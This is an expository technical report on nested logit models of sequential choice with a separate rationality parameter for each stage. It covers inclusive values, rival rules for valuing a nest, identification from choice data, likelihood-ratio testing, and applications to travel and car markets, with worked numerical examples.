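# Nested logit models of sequential choice with a separate rationality parameter for each stage

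## How noisy choice is modelled in one stage and in two

A nested logit model is a statistical model of how people choose one option from a finite set when the options fall into groups. The chooser first picks a group, called a nest, and then picks an option inside it. For example, a household chooses a town and then a house, or a commuter chooses public transport and then the bus. Choice at each stage is noisy, so better options are more likely to be chosen but never certain. Each stage has its own rationality parameter, a number that sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. The model can therefore describe someone who chooses towns carefully and houses erratically, or the reverse. Transport planners and economists developed the model in the 1970s to forecast demand for travel and housing, and researchers have since used related models in fields as different as game theory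 and robotics.

### Choice in a single stage

The building block is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit rule. If option j has value u_j, the chooser takes it with probability

P(j) = exp(beta u_j) / [sum over all options k of exp(beta u_k)]

where beta is the rationality parameter. At beta = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever its value. As beta grows, probability piles up on the best option, and in the limit the chooser always takes it. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*, write the same rule with a "temperature" equal to 1/beta. Take two options worth 2 and 0. With beta = 1 the chooser takes the better one with probability 0.881. Lowering beta to 0.1 brings that down to 0.550, hardly better than a coin toss, and raising it to 5 brings it up to 0.99995. These figures depend on the unit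 of value: if an analyst switches from dollars to cents, every u grows a hundredfold, and a beta one hundredth as large then gives the same choices.

Under this rule, the odds of choosing option j over option k are exp(beta(u_j − u_k)), whatever else is on the menu. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on it in 1959. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2021) reports that Luce proved choice probabilities satisfy IIA for every pair of options exactly when they are proportional to some fixed index of attractiveness. The softmax rule is the case in which that index is exp(beta u).

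IIA fails when some options closely resemble each other. Suppose a commuter takes a red bus or a train with probability one half each, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Intuitively, the train's probability should stay at one half, and the two buses should split the other half. The softmax rule instead assigns one third to each option, so the train's predicted share falls. The nested logit addresses this by putting the two buses in their own nest.

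Beta can measure either error or variety of taste. In the first account, the chooser has settled values but misjudges them or slips, so a low beta describes a careless person. In the second, which economists call a random utility model, each person takes the option that is truly best for them, but the analyst knows only the typical value u_j and not the personal circumstances that also matter, such as a bad knee or a friend on the same train. The textbook chapter *Discrete choice models* shows that if an independent random term from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right tail) is added to each u_j, the probability that option j has the highest total is given exactly by the softmax formula. This hidden term has a standard deviation of about 1.28/beta, so a low beta here means that tastes vary widely and doesn't imply carelessness. The two accounts give the same probabilities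 in a single stage, but different ones when a person must value a choice they have yet to make.

### Adding a second stage

Write g for a nest, and beta1 and beta2 for the rationality parameters of the first and second stage. Inside a nest, the second stage is an ordinary softmax:

P(j|g) = exp(beta2 u_j) / [sum over k in g of exp(beta2 u_k)]

The first stage is a softmax over nests, and for that each nest needs a single value. The nested logit uses the inclusive value, or logsum:

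I_g = (1/beta2) log [sum over k in g of exp(beta2 u_k)]

P(g) = exp(beta1 I_g) / [sum over all nests h of exp(beta1 I_h)]

The probability of choosing option j is the probability of choosing its nest g times the probability of choosing j within that nest, P(j) = P(g) × P(j|g). The chooser picks a nest first and then an option, but the calculation starts with the options and works back to the nests.

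The report uses one small example from here on. Nest A holds two options, worth 2 and 0, and nest B holds one option, worth 1.9. Let beta2 = 1 and beta1 = 5, so that the chooser is more sensitive to differences in value between nests than within them. In nest A the exponentials are 7.389 and 1, which sum to 8.389, and the logarithm of that sum, 2.127, is the inclusive value of A. The inclusive value of a nest with one option is that option's value, so B's is 1.9. The gap of 0.227, multiplied by 5, gives odds of about 3.1 to 1 for A, or a probability of 0.757. Once in A, the chooser takes the option worth 2 with probability 0.881. The final probabilities are 0.666 for the option worth 2, 0.090 for the option worth 0 and 0.243 for the option worth 1.9.

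Notation differs a good deal between fields. Econometric texts usually leave the factor 1/beta2 out of the inclusive value and put it into the coefficient instead, since

beta1 I_g = (beta1/beta2) log [sum over k in g of exp(beta2 u_k)]

The ratio beta1/beta2 is the dissimilarity parameter. It equals 5 in the example, though econometricians normally require it to be at most 1. Some nests may also have noisier choices within them than others. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) gives each nest its own scale parameter, which amounts to a separate beta2 for each nest.

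### Equal parameters: the tree disappears

Suppose both stages have the same parameter, beta. Then exp(beta I_g) is just the sum of exp(beta u_k) over the options in the nest, because the factor beta cancels 1/beta and the exponential undoes the logarithm. The probability of nest g is its own sum divided by the sum over all options. The probability of option j within the nest is exp(beta u_j) divided by the nest's sum. Multiply the two, and the nest's sum drops out:

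P(j) = exp(beta u_j) / [sum over all options in all nests of exp(beta u_k)]

This is the single softmax over final options. In the example, with beta1 = beta2 = 1, nest A has probability 0.556, and the option worth 2 has probability 0.556 × 0.881 = 0.490. Applying softmax directly to 2, 0 and 1.9 also gives 0.490. How the analyst draws the nests doesn't affect the probabilities in this case, and IIA holds across the whole set.

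When the parameters differ, the grouping matters. In the two-bus example, suppose the train and both buses have the same value and the buses share a nest. The odds of choosing the bus nest over the train are then 2 raised to the power beta1/beta2. When the ratio beta1/beta2 is one, the buses together take two thirds of the commuters, as in softmax. As the ratio falls towards zero, their share falls towards one half, which is the common-sense answer. IIA still holds between options in the same nest, whatever the ratio.

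### What the inclusive value contains

The number 2.127 looks odd at first, since nest A holds nothing worth more than 2. The surplus has an exact meaning, and a few lines of algebra bring it out. The second-stage formula can be written as P(j|g) = exp(beta2(u_j − I_g)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

I_g = u_j − (1/beta2) log P(j|g)

for every option j in the nest. In nest A the option worth 2 gives 2 + 0.127, and the option worth 0 gives 0 + 2.127, the same total both times. Since the equation holds for each option, it also holds for their average. Weighting each line by P(j|g) and adding up yields

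I_g = [mean value of the noisy choice within g] + (1/beta2) × [entropy of that choice]

where entropy is minus the sum of P(j|g) log P(j|g), a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when the chooser always takes the same option, and at most log N when there are N options. In nest A the mean value is 0.881 × 2 = 1.762, the entropy is 0.365, and with beta2 = 1 they add up to 2.127.

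Mertikopoulos and Sandholm give a stronger form of this identity. Of all probability distributions over the options, softmax maximises mean value plus entropy/beta, and the maximum is the logsum. They extend the result to nested choice when beta1 is no larger than beta2. In two stages, nested logit maximises the mean value of the final options, plus 1/beta1 times the entropy of the choice between nests, plus 1/beta2 times the average entropy within them. Each rationality parameter thus sets how much unpredictability counts at its own stage. Reversing the sign turns the entropy terms into a penalty on precise choice, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) derives nested logit probabilities from a cost of information of this general type.

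Hidden taste is a good reason to value a nest more when the choice inside it is unpredictable. If the noise stands for preferences that the chooser knows or will soon discover, a nest with two options gives two chances of finding something that suits. The inclusive value is the expected value of the better of the two options, including the hidden part of their value. *Discrete choice models* interprets the term this way, as the extra utility from being able to choose the best alternative in the nest. Someone who takes the option worth 0 does so because they prefer it that day to the option worth 2.

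This reasoning fails when the noise represents error. A chooser who takes the option worth 0 by mistake gets 0, and the average outcome in nest A is 1.762. The inclusive value is 0.365 higher, but that excess is a by-product of the algebra that the chooser never receives. The discrepancy grows as the second stage gets noisier. At beta2 = 0.1 the inclusive value of nest A is 7.98, about four times the value of its best option. This is reasonable for a population with very scattered tastes, since the hidden terms then have a standard deviation of nearly 13 and the larger of two draws is often large. It is absurd as a description of a person who picks almost at random between options worth 2 and 0.

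Even when the noise comes from taste, the tree need not describe a sequence in time. The textbook chapter *Nested Logit Model* notes that two levels of choice are a convenient interpretation and that the standard derivation assumes nothing about the process of choosing. In that derivation, a person knows all their tastes from the start and compares all the final options at once. Options in the same nest share part of the hidden term. For example, two buses share whatever a commuter dislikes about buses.

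*A Sequential Foundation for Two-Level Nested Logit* (Luparello, 2026) proves, however, that a real sequence can produce the same formulas. The consumer first learns a random taste term for each nest, but not yet the terms for the options inside. The consumer estimates each nest's value as I_g, the expected value of choosing the best option there later, adds the nest's own taste term, and picks the nest with the highest total. This gives a softmax over inclusive values with parameter beta1. The consumer then learns the option-level terms and picks the best option in that nest, which gives a softmax with parameter beta2. The argument needs only independent Gumbel terms at each stage. When beta1 is no larger than beta2, the sequential and all-at-once accounts yield identical probabilities, so final choices alone cannot show which is right.

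### Three ways to value a nest

The inclusive value is not the only candidate for the first stage. A chooser might value a nest at the mean value of the noisy choice to come, or at the value of its best option. The three valuation rules correspond to different beliefs about the second stage. Inclusive value suits a person who expects to learn their tastes before choosing. Mean value suits someone who knows they will make mistakes and allows for them. Best option suits someone who will make the same mistakes but does not foresee any. The second-stage probabilities are identical in all three cases, and yet the results for the example, with beta1 = 5 and beta2 = 1, differ widely:

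| Valuation rule | Value of nest A | Probability of nest A | Option worth 2 | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive value | 2.127 | 0.757 | 0.666 | 0.090 | 0.243 |
| Mean value | 1.762 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.040 | 0.666 |
| Best option | 2 | 0.622 | 0.548 | 0.074 | 0.378 |

The chooser picks nest A over nest B three times in four under inclusive value but only one time in three under mean value, so the ranking of the nests reverses. The option worth 0 causes this reversal. Without it, nest A would hold only the option worth 2, and all three rules would give A a probability of 0.622. Adding the poor option leaves that probability unchanged under the best-option rule. Under the mean rule, it cuts the probability nearly in half, because the chooser anticipates that it might pick the poor option. Under inclusive value, it raises the probability of A and also raises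 the probability of the option worth 2 from 0.622 to 0.666, which can happen only when beta1/beta2 is above one.

The choice of rule matters most when the first stage is precise (high beta1) and the second is noisy (low beta2). With beta1 = 0.5, the chooser hardly responds to differences between nests, and the probabilities of A under the three rules are 0.528, 0.483 and 0.512, in the order of the table. With beta2 = 5, the second stage has almost no noise, and all three rules give A a value of 2.000 to three decimals.

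Of the three valuation rules, only the inclusive value gives nested logit. All three belong to a broader family that Kovach and Tserenjigmid call nested stochastic choice, in which a nest can have any attractiveness and the choice inside it follows Luce's rule. Nested logit is the special case in which a nest's attractiveness is a power of the summed attractiveness of its options. Here the summed attractiveness is the sum of exp(beta2 u_k) and the power is beta1/beta2, which gives exp(beta1 I_g). The example shows why the other two rules fail this condition. If a single option worth 2.127 replaces the contents of nest A, the sum of exponentials stays at 8.389, so under nested logit the nest must keep the same attractiveness. But its mean value rises from 1.762 to 2.127 and its best option from 2 to 2.127, so under the mean and best-option rules the probability of A changes.

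The mean-value and best-option rules also do not reduce to a single softmax. With beta1 = beta2 = 1 again, a single softmax gives odds of 1.105 for the option worth 2 against the option worth 1.9, and the inclusive-value rule gives the same odds. The mean-value rule gives 0.767 and the best-option rule gives 0.973, so both make the better option less likely than the worse one. Under these two rules, the probabilities also depend on how the analyst groups the options, even when both stages are equally noisy. For example, under the mean-value rule the option worth 0 has probability 0.055 in the original tree, but 0.124 if the analyst groups the options worth 2 and 1.9 together and leaves the option worth 0 on its own.

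### How the logsum won out

Researchers took some years to arrive at the logsum. In the early 1970s, transport planners wanted to split a trip into linked choices of destination, mode and route, and needed a way to carry the later choices back into the earlier ones. Ben-Akiva and Koppelman, in *Multidimensional Choice Models*, listed several ways to summarise travel times and fares across routes: the average weighted by choice probability, a plain sum, and the figure for the best route. They pointed out that the weighted average keeps expected spending consistent between stages. They also saw that partitioning the same options differently would change the predictions, and attributed this to the noise in choice and the way later stages enter earlier ones. They noted that the partition would not matter if choice were a deterministic search for the optimum.

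The nested logit goes back to Moshe Ben-Akiva's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Structure of passenger travel demand models* (1973), and to the economist Daniel McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978). McFadden credits Luce with the single-stage model and Ben-Akiva with the correct definition of the inclusive value, after an earlier application had used an unsatisfactory one. McFadden showed that the nested formulas follow from a random utility model in which hidden tastes are correlated within a nest, which gave the logsum a foundation that the average and the best option lacked.

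McFadden also worked out how two existing housing studies related to the new model. In a study of Pittsburgh, John Quigley valued each type of housing by its best available dwelling. This best-option rule is the limit of nested logit as beta2 goes to infinity with beta1 fixed, so it is exact only when the second stage has no noise. In a study of Washington, D.C., Steven Lerman valued each census tract by the average utility of its dwellings plus a multiple of the logarithm of their number. When all N dwellings in a tract are equally good, the inclusive value is their common value plus (log N)/beta2, and Lerman's formula is exactly the nested logit, with beta1/beta2 as the coefficient on log N. A single softmax over dwellings would require this coefficient to be one, and the best-option rule would require it to be zero. Lerman's estimate was 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094, which is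 significantly different from both.

The choice of rule can still change practical conclusions. Kato, Kaneko and Inoue (2003), in *交通プロジェクトの利用者便益評価におけるOD間代表一般化費用に関する諸問題*, measured the benefits of railway projects in the Tokyo area by minimum cost, weighted average cost and logsum. The three methods nearly agreed for the widening of the Odakyu Odawara line to four tracks, but the logsum gave considerably larger benefits than the other two for building the Namboku subway line. Kato et al. found that the ordering depends on the existing network and on the project, including whether it involves new construction. A new line adds an option for some travellers, and the logsum counts an extra option as a gain even when that option is not the best one.

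### More than two stages

Nothing in the construction stops at two. Number the stages from the first choice, with parameters beta1, beta2 and so on, and let every final option have its own value u_j. Working backwards, a node n at which the chooser makes the stage-k choice has value

V_n = (1/beta_k) log [sum over the branches m at n of exp(beta_k V_m)]

and the chooser takes branch m with probability exp(beta_k(V_m − V_n)). The probability of a final option is the product of these terms along the path that leads to it. Luparello and Mertikopoulos and Sandholm both give this recursion for any number of levels. Wherever two successive stages share the same parameter, they merge into one, by the same cancellation as before.

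Now suppose that before choosing between A and B, a person decides whether to enter the tree, and that staying out is worth 2. If the choice between A and B has a rationality parameter of 5, their values of 2.127 and 1.9 combine into a value of 2.183 for the tree. If the entry decision has a parameter of 1, the person enters with probability 0.546.

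## When choice data can tell several rationality parameters from one

Two rationality parameters fitted to real choices will nearly always differ. Whether the difference means anything depends on what the analyst knows about the values at stake, which menus people faced and how many choices the data include. Some theorists also argue on principle that a consistent chooser has only one parameter.

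### Arguments for a single parameter

In reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards, softmax with one beta is the standard model of noisy choice. Pitis (2026) derives it from axioms in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. The chooser moves through a series of states, picking an action in each and collecting rewards. Two of the axioms are standard. Preferences over gambles among fixed plans obey expected utility theory, so each plan has a numerical value. Preferences are also consistent over time, so a person who prefers one continuation to another on reaching a state also prefers it beforehand. Together, these axioms imply that an action's value is its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the average value of the next state.

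The other two axioms govern the choice within a state. The first is a form of IIA. The odds of action a over action b depend only on the difference between their values, and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. The second is monotonicity. A better action is more likely to be chosen, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu. Pitis proves from the four axioms that choice follows the softmax rule with a single beta and that the value of a state is its inclusive value.

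The proof has three steps. Let ψ(d) be the odds of one action over another whose value is lower by d. With three actions, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so

ψ(d1 + d2) = ψ(d1) × ψ(d2)

and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, exp(beta d). That gives softmax. The second step finds f(p), the value a menu loses when it loses an action of probability p. A menu must have the same value whatever the order in which one adds its actions, and this requirement leaves only f(p) = −(1/beta) log(1 − p). In nest A of the running example, where beta2 = 1, the option worth 0 has probability 0.119, and −log(1 − 0.119) is 0.127. Removing that option does lower the inclusive value by 0.127, from 2.127 to 2. Adding up such terms for a whole menu yields the logsum. The third step puts the logsum into the formula for the value of an action,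 which links each state to the next.

The value part of the IIA axiom excludes the other two valuation rules because, under both, the loss in value from removing an action doesn't determine that action's probability. Under the mean-value rule, removing one of n equally good actions doesn't lower the value, whatever n is, yet the action's probability is 1/n. Under the best-option rule, removing any inferior action doesn't lower the value, though inferior actions differ in probability.

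Beta is the same in every state because Pitis imposes the axioms on a single choice rule, "applied uniformly across states". If each state had its own rule, the first step would give exp(beta_s d) in state s, with a separate beta for each state. The second step would give an inclusive value with the same beta_s, and the third would link the states as before, but no step would make the betas equal. For example, a nested logit with beta1 = 5 and beta2 = 1 satisfies every axiom except uniformity.

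Pitis presents the axioms as advice on designing agents, and a designer may well want one rule everywhere. But the claim that people use one rule everywhere could be false. The proof also needs at least three actions. With only two, any increasing function of the value difference satisfies the IIA axiom, so the axioms don't even imply softmax in a tree with two branches at every stage.

A second argument reaches one beta without assuming uniformity. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023), in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*, consider separate decisions whose payoffs add up, such as two test questions that each pay 1 for a right answer. One can treat the pair as a single choice among four combinations. Right-then-wrong and wrong-then-right both pay 1 in total, so monotonicity, applied to the pair, requires them to be equally likely. If the two answers are also statistically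 independent, then

P(first right) × P(second wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second right)

so the odds of a right answer must be the same for both questions. Sandomirskiy and colleagues extend this reasoning to menus of any kind, and prove that monotonicity, continuity and independence across separate decisions together imply a softmax with one beta.

Suppose a person has a beta of 1 on the first question and 4 on the second. The probability of answering wrong then right is 26%, and that of answering right then wrong is 1.3%, although both pay the same. This violates the monotonicity axiom, but someone who cares only about the total could produce the same pattern by answering the first question in a noisy room and the second in a quiet one. Monotonicity is appealing for a single decision, but applying it to a pair means assuming that slips are equally likely in both parts, which is nearly the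 argument's conclusion.

### What one parameter implies about similar options

The main objection to a single beta is the problem of the red and blue buses: identical copies of an option draw probability away from everything else. In a nested logit, replacing the only option in a nest with n copies multiplies the odds of the nest by n^(beta1/beta2). Pitis gives the example of a language model that must choose among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. With one beta, the paraphrases get 91% of the probability. If they form a nest and beta1/beta2 is 0.5, their odds fall from 10 to about 3.2, and they get 76%. With a ratio of 0.1, they get 56%. Pitis recommends the nested logit when this problem arises, and suggests checking for it by fixing two actions and seeing whether their odds change when other actions are added or removed.

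A change in the odds is evidence against a single softmax, but it does not by itself establish a second rationality parameter. There are two rival explanations in route choice modeling. In a recursive logit, a driver at each junction chooses the next stretch of road by a softmax that accounts for the rest of the trip. One variant gives each junction its own beta, and *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) reports that it often fits better than the version with a single beta. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) instead keeps one beta and subtracts a penalty, kappa times the logarithm of the number of options, from the value of each junction.

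The two explanations can make the same predictions when a nest contains identical copies of an option. Under the penalty, n copies multiply the odds of choosing the nest by n^(1 − beta kappa), which equals the nested logit factor n^(beta1/beta2) for a suitable kappa. The predictions differ when a nearly worthless option is added to a nest. In a nested logit, the option hardly affects the odds of choosing the nest because it adds almost nothing to the inclusive value. Under the penalty, the nest becomes less attractive because the option adds as much to the penalty as any other.

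### Which menus reveal the nests

In many data sets the analyst sees only final choices and has to guess the tree. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* notes that the estimates, including those that guide policy, depend on how the analyst groups the options. Kovach and Tserenjigmid work out when the analyst can infer the groups from the choices.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid call two options similar if IIA holds between them on every menu, meaning that no third option changes their odds. Their main axiom, Independence of Symmetric Alternatives, requires that adding an option x leave the odds between a and b unchanged if a and b are both similar to x or both dissimilar to it. For example, adding a train should not change the odds between the red bus and the blue bus. The axiom does not restrict the case in which x is similar to only one of the two, and extending it to that case gives IIA.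 They prove that, when at least three options are mutually dissimilar, the axiom holds exactly when choices follow their general nested model, nested stochastic choice. Similarity then sorts the options into nests, and the sorting is unique apart from degenerate cases.

The degenerate cases are those with equal parameters. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) notes that splitting a nest with a ratio of one into single options changes no choice probability. We therefore cannot tell from the data where a stage begins if the chooser is equally precise before and after that point.

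A further axiom, Log Ratio Invariance, narrows the general model to the nested logit and also provides a way to measure beta1/beta2. Suppose the options are a bus a, a group A of other buses, and a train as the outside option. When all the buses are available, the odds of choosing from A over a measure how much more attractive the group is in the second stage. The first-stage figure is the odds of choosing from A over the train when only A and the train are available, divided by the odds of choosing a over the train when only a and the train are available. The logarithm of the first-stage figure divided by the logarithm of the second-stage figure is beta1/beta2, and the axiom requires this ratio to be the same for every group. If A contains four buses identical to a, the second-stage figure is 4. If replacing a with these four buses doubles the odds of choosing a bus over the train, then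 beta1/beta2 = log 2/log 4 = 0.5.

The mean-value and best-option rules, which do not give nested logit, satisfy the first axiom but violate this one, so choices from varied menus can test the valuation rule as well as reveal the nests. Kovach and Tserenjigmid also offer an axiom that does not use logarithms. If A beats B within a nest by a wider margin than A' beats B', the same must hold when each group competes with an outsider. This axiom implies nested logit when the set of options contains a similar rival for every option at every choice probability.

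Real choice frequencies never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Kovach and Tserenjigmid score each possible grouping by how badly the data violate IIA within and between its nests, and choose the grouping with the lowest score. In simulations with six options in two nests, the method found the true nests in every trial with small errors and in 391 of 400 trials with the largest errors. The method needs choices from many menus, because if every person faces the same menu, a single softmax with freely chosen utilities fits any shares perfectly and the data contain no information about nests.

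The cross-nested logit, in which an option can belong partly to several nests, is more flexible but still needs structure. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if the analyst restricts neither the nests nor the parameters, this model can reproduce any choice probabilities, so no data could count against it.

### What the analyst must know about values

Suppose now that the analyst knows the tree. In a single stage with known values, the log odds between two options equal beta times the difference in their values, so beta can be calculated from the choice probabilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that one menu with two options of unequal value is enough to determine beta.

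With two stages, the analyst does this twice, starting with the last stage. In the running example, the log odds of choosing the option worth 2 over the option worth 0 in nest A are 2. Dividing by the value difference of 2 gives beta2 = 1. The analyst can then calculate the inclusive values of nests A and B, which are 2.127 and 1.9. The log odds of choosing nest A over nest B are 1.135, and dividing by the difference in inclusive values, 0.227, gives beta1 = 5. The method requires at least one nest with two options of unequal value, and two nests of unequal inclusive value. Nest B has only one option, so it doesn't help estimate beta2. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) notes that the scale parameter of a single-option nest cancels out of the choice probabilities, and fixes it at 1.

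The estimate of beta1 also depends on the rule used to value each nest. With the same choice probabilities, an analyst who assumes the best-option rule divides 1.135 by 0.1 and gets a beta1 of about 11. Under the mean-value rule, nest A is worth less than nest B, so the estimate is −8.2. A negative value would signal a problem, but 11 looks reasonable. Only further choices, with different options in the nests, would show that the best-option rule doesn't fit.

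Beta is harder to identify when the values are unknown, because a change in the scale of utility and the opposite change in beta cancel out, as in the example of dollars and cents. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that analysts therefore usually set the parameter to 1 and estimate the coefficients of utility, but warns that a parameter still exists even if data cannot identify it. Heiss adds that choice probabilities also stay the same if every utility rises by the same constant. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right beta is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of rewards.

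With two stages, choice data still can't separate the rationality parameters from the scale of utility, but they can identify the ratio of beta1 to beta2. If every u is multiplied by c and beta2 is divided by c, every inclusive value grows c-fold. Dividing beta1 by c as well then leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choices alone can therefore show that a person is half as sensitive to value between nests as within them, but not whether that person is careful or careless overall. This is why econometricians have two versions of the nested logit that look different. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* explains that they differ only in which scale parameter they normalise.

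Even the ratio can be estimated only when options enter or leave a nest, or change in value, while the nest's general appeal stays the same. Analysts often give each nest a constant for this appeal, such as the comfort of trains. If these constants are free, they can match any first-stage shares from one menu, whatever beta1 is.

When the payoffs are known, their scale is fixed and both rationality parameters can be estimated. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study a similar problem in competitive games, where an observer tries to infer two noisy players' payoffs from their actions. A precise player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake. Virk and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the overall size of the payoffs can recover both the payoffs and the rationality parameter, beta, provided that the game has enough variety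 and the players don't choose uniformly at random. If the observer assumes payoffs twice as large as the true ones, the estimated beta is half its true value, but the estimated relative importance of different features of the payoff is still correct. Paying experimental participants in money also fixes the scale, as long as their utility is roughly proportional to money over the sums involved.

### Discounting looks like a lower beta1

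Even when payoffs are known, choice data may not distinguish discounting from lower precision at the first stage. Suppose the first stage has no payoff of its own, and the chooser discounts later value by a factor gamma between 0 and 1. With the same beta at both stages, the chooser picks nest g with probability proportional to exp(beta × gamma × I_g). This is a nested logit with beta2 = beta and beta1 = gamma × beta. A person who is equally precise at both stages but gives later value half weight therefore has the same choice probabilities as a person who doesn't discount but is half as precise at the first stage. Luparello notes that in earlier dynamic models by John Rust and Kenneth Train, the coefficient on the logsum is such a weight on future utility. Because gamma is at most 1, discounting alone can't explain a beta1/beta2 ratio above 1, such as the 5 in the running example.

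The formula also bears on a question that Pitis leaves open, whether IIA within each state implies IIA among whole sequences of actions. It does in a two-stage tree without chance or discounting, because with equal parameters the model reduces to an ordinary logit over whole sequences. If the discount factor gamma is below one, the effective ratio is gamma, and IIA among sequences fails because adding an option to one nest changes the odds between that nest's existing options and those elsewhere.

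Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, recall the standard result that, without further restrictions, any discount factor from zero up to one fits choice data perfectly with some set of utilities. Applied researchers therefore often pick a value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord show that the data narrow the discount factor to a few candidates, though not always to one, when something shifts later value but not current utility, such as news about upcoming games for a console. Their model has noise of the same known form and size in every period, so it assumes equal rationality parameters at all stages and cannot be used to test whether they are equal.

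An experimenter who controls the payoffs can separate beta1 from gamma by adding an immediate payoff r_g for choosing nest g at the first stage. The probability of choosing g is then proportional to exp(beta1(r_g + gamma I_g)). An extra unit of immediate payoff shifts the log odds of choosing g by beta1, and an extra unit of later value I_g shifts them by beta1 × gamma. Dividing the second shift by the first gives gamma.

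### What pooling hides

A person makes two separate choices, each between a right and a wrong option that differ in value by 1, with a beta of 1 in the first choice and 4 in the second. An analyst who observes both choices equally often and fits a single beta will get about 1.79, the value at which the predicted success rate equals the average of the two true rates.

| | First choice | Second choice |
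|---|---|---|
| True beta | 1 | 4 |
| True rate of correct choices | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Rate predicted with one beta of 1.79 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| True value difference | 1 | 1 |
| Value difference inferred with one beta of 1.79 | 0.56 | 2.24 |

The pooled model predicts the average well but both choices badly. It puts the error rate in the second choice at 14%, eight times the true rate. The pooled beta also depends on the share of observations that come from each choice, even for the same person. If nine tenths came from the first choice, it would be 1.13.

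In the last row of the table, an observer who assumes that beta is 1.79 infers that the second choice matters four times as much to the person as the first, although both matter equally. Robots that learn what people want from their choices face the same difficulty.

### Testing one parameter against two

The one-parameter model is the special case of the two-parameter model in which beta1 = beta2, so the two-parameter model always fits at least as well. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether it fits better than chance would explain. The test takes the logarithm of the probability that each fitted model gives to the observed choices, and doubles the difference between the two. If the parameters are equal, the result follows, in large samples, a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because the models differ by one parameter. It then exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

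Suppose the person above makes each choice 100 times and gets 73 and 98 right. The log-likelihood is −82.79 with one beta and −68.13 with two, which gives a test statistic of 29.3. If the betas were equal, a value that large would occur less than once in a million such experiments. About 13 pairs of choices at the true rates would be enough for the statistic to reach 3.84, the 5% critical value. If the true betas were 1 and 1.2, it would take about a thousand pairs, so failing to reject a single beta in a small experiment is weak evidence that the betas are equal.

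The threshold of 3.84 assumes that the analyst chose the tree in advance and let the ratio beta1/beta2 fall on either side of one. An analyst who tries many trees and keeps the best has in effect used more than one extra parameter. An analyst who restricts the ratio to at most one should use a lower threshold of 2.71, because a ratio of one, which means a single beta, is then at the edge of the permitted range.

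Differences between people can also produce a false positive. Suppose half of a population has a beta of 1 at both stages and the other half has a beta of 4 at both. If the value difference is 1 in the first choice and 3 in the second, fitting each stage separately to the pooled data gives betas of 1.79 and 1.24. With enough data, the test will reject a single beta, although each person has the same beta at both stages. Estimating the parameters separately for each person, or letting beta vary across people, avoids this. Sandomirskiy and colleagues describe a sign of such variation: people who get one choice right are more likely to get the other right, whereas the two results are uncorrelated if everyone has the same beta.

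A second beta can also pick up changes unrelated to precision. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* compares a four-parameter model with one softmax temperature, the inverse of beta, to a five-parameter model with separate temperatures for trials with and without reinforcement. It attributes the better performance without reinforcement to a weaker general bias towards acting, which is a different parameter. Comparing one beta with two could not have revealed this unless the analyst had also fitted a model in which the bias changes.

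The analyst can also fit both models to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. An extra parameter that has only fitted noise will tend to make these predictions worse. Holding out random trials tests for little more than that, because they come from the same menus as the fitted trials. Holding out whole menus is a more demanding test. Suppose the analyst has estimated beta1/beta2 at 0.5 from choices between a train and one or two buses, and then looks at choices between a train and five buses, all six equally good. The model with one beta predicts odds of 5 to 1 for taking a bus, and the model with two predicts 2.2 to 1.

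## Travellers and car buyers

Most published estimates of beta1 and beta2 come from studies of travel and of markets such as cars, and the economists who make them rarely assume that people choose in stages. They usually treat a nest as a set of options that share something the analyst cannot observe. *Beyond the Main Mode* (2026), a study of door-to-door journeys, gives a typical reason for using one: cycling to the station and taking the train probably has a lot in common with walking there and taking the train. Someone who dislikes crowded carriages will dislike both. If the cycle racks close, people who used to cycle are therefore more likely to walk to the same train than a single softmax predicts, because softmax spreads them over all remaining options in proportion to their shares.

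The same study also considers separate nests for each of the four components of a train trip. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* calls the choice of nests in many applications ad hoc. Analysts have therefore wanted a rule for rejecting bad trees, and random utility theory provides one.

### Why random utility requires beta1 to be at most beta2

In the standard reading, travellers know all their own tastes and compare all the final options at once. The hidden part of an option's value is the sum of two independent terms, one shared by the whole nest and one specific to that option. In a nested logit, the standard deviation is about 1.28/beta1 for the sum and about 1.28/beta2 for the option's own term. A sum of independent terms varies at least as much as each of its terms, so beta1 cannot exceed beta2.

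The dissimilarity parameter, beta1/beta2, then measures how much tastes differ within a nest. The correlation between the hidden values of two options in the same nest is 1 − (beta1/beta2)². It is zero when beta1 and beta2 are equal and 0.75 when their ratio is one half. With beta1 = 4 and beta2 = 1, the formula gives −15, which is impossible because a correlation cannot be below −1.

The limit also has a behavioural meaning. Suppose option k improves by the same amount for everyone. In a random utility model, each person then either switches to k or keeps their original choice. Nobody switches to another option j, because j's utility has changed only relative to k's. Improving k can therefore never raise the share of j.

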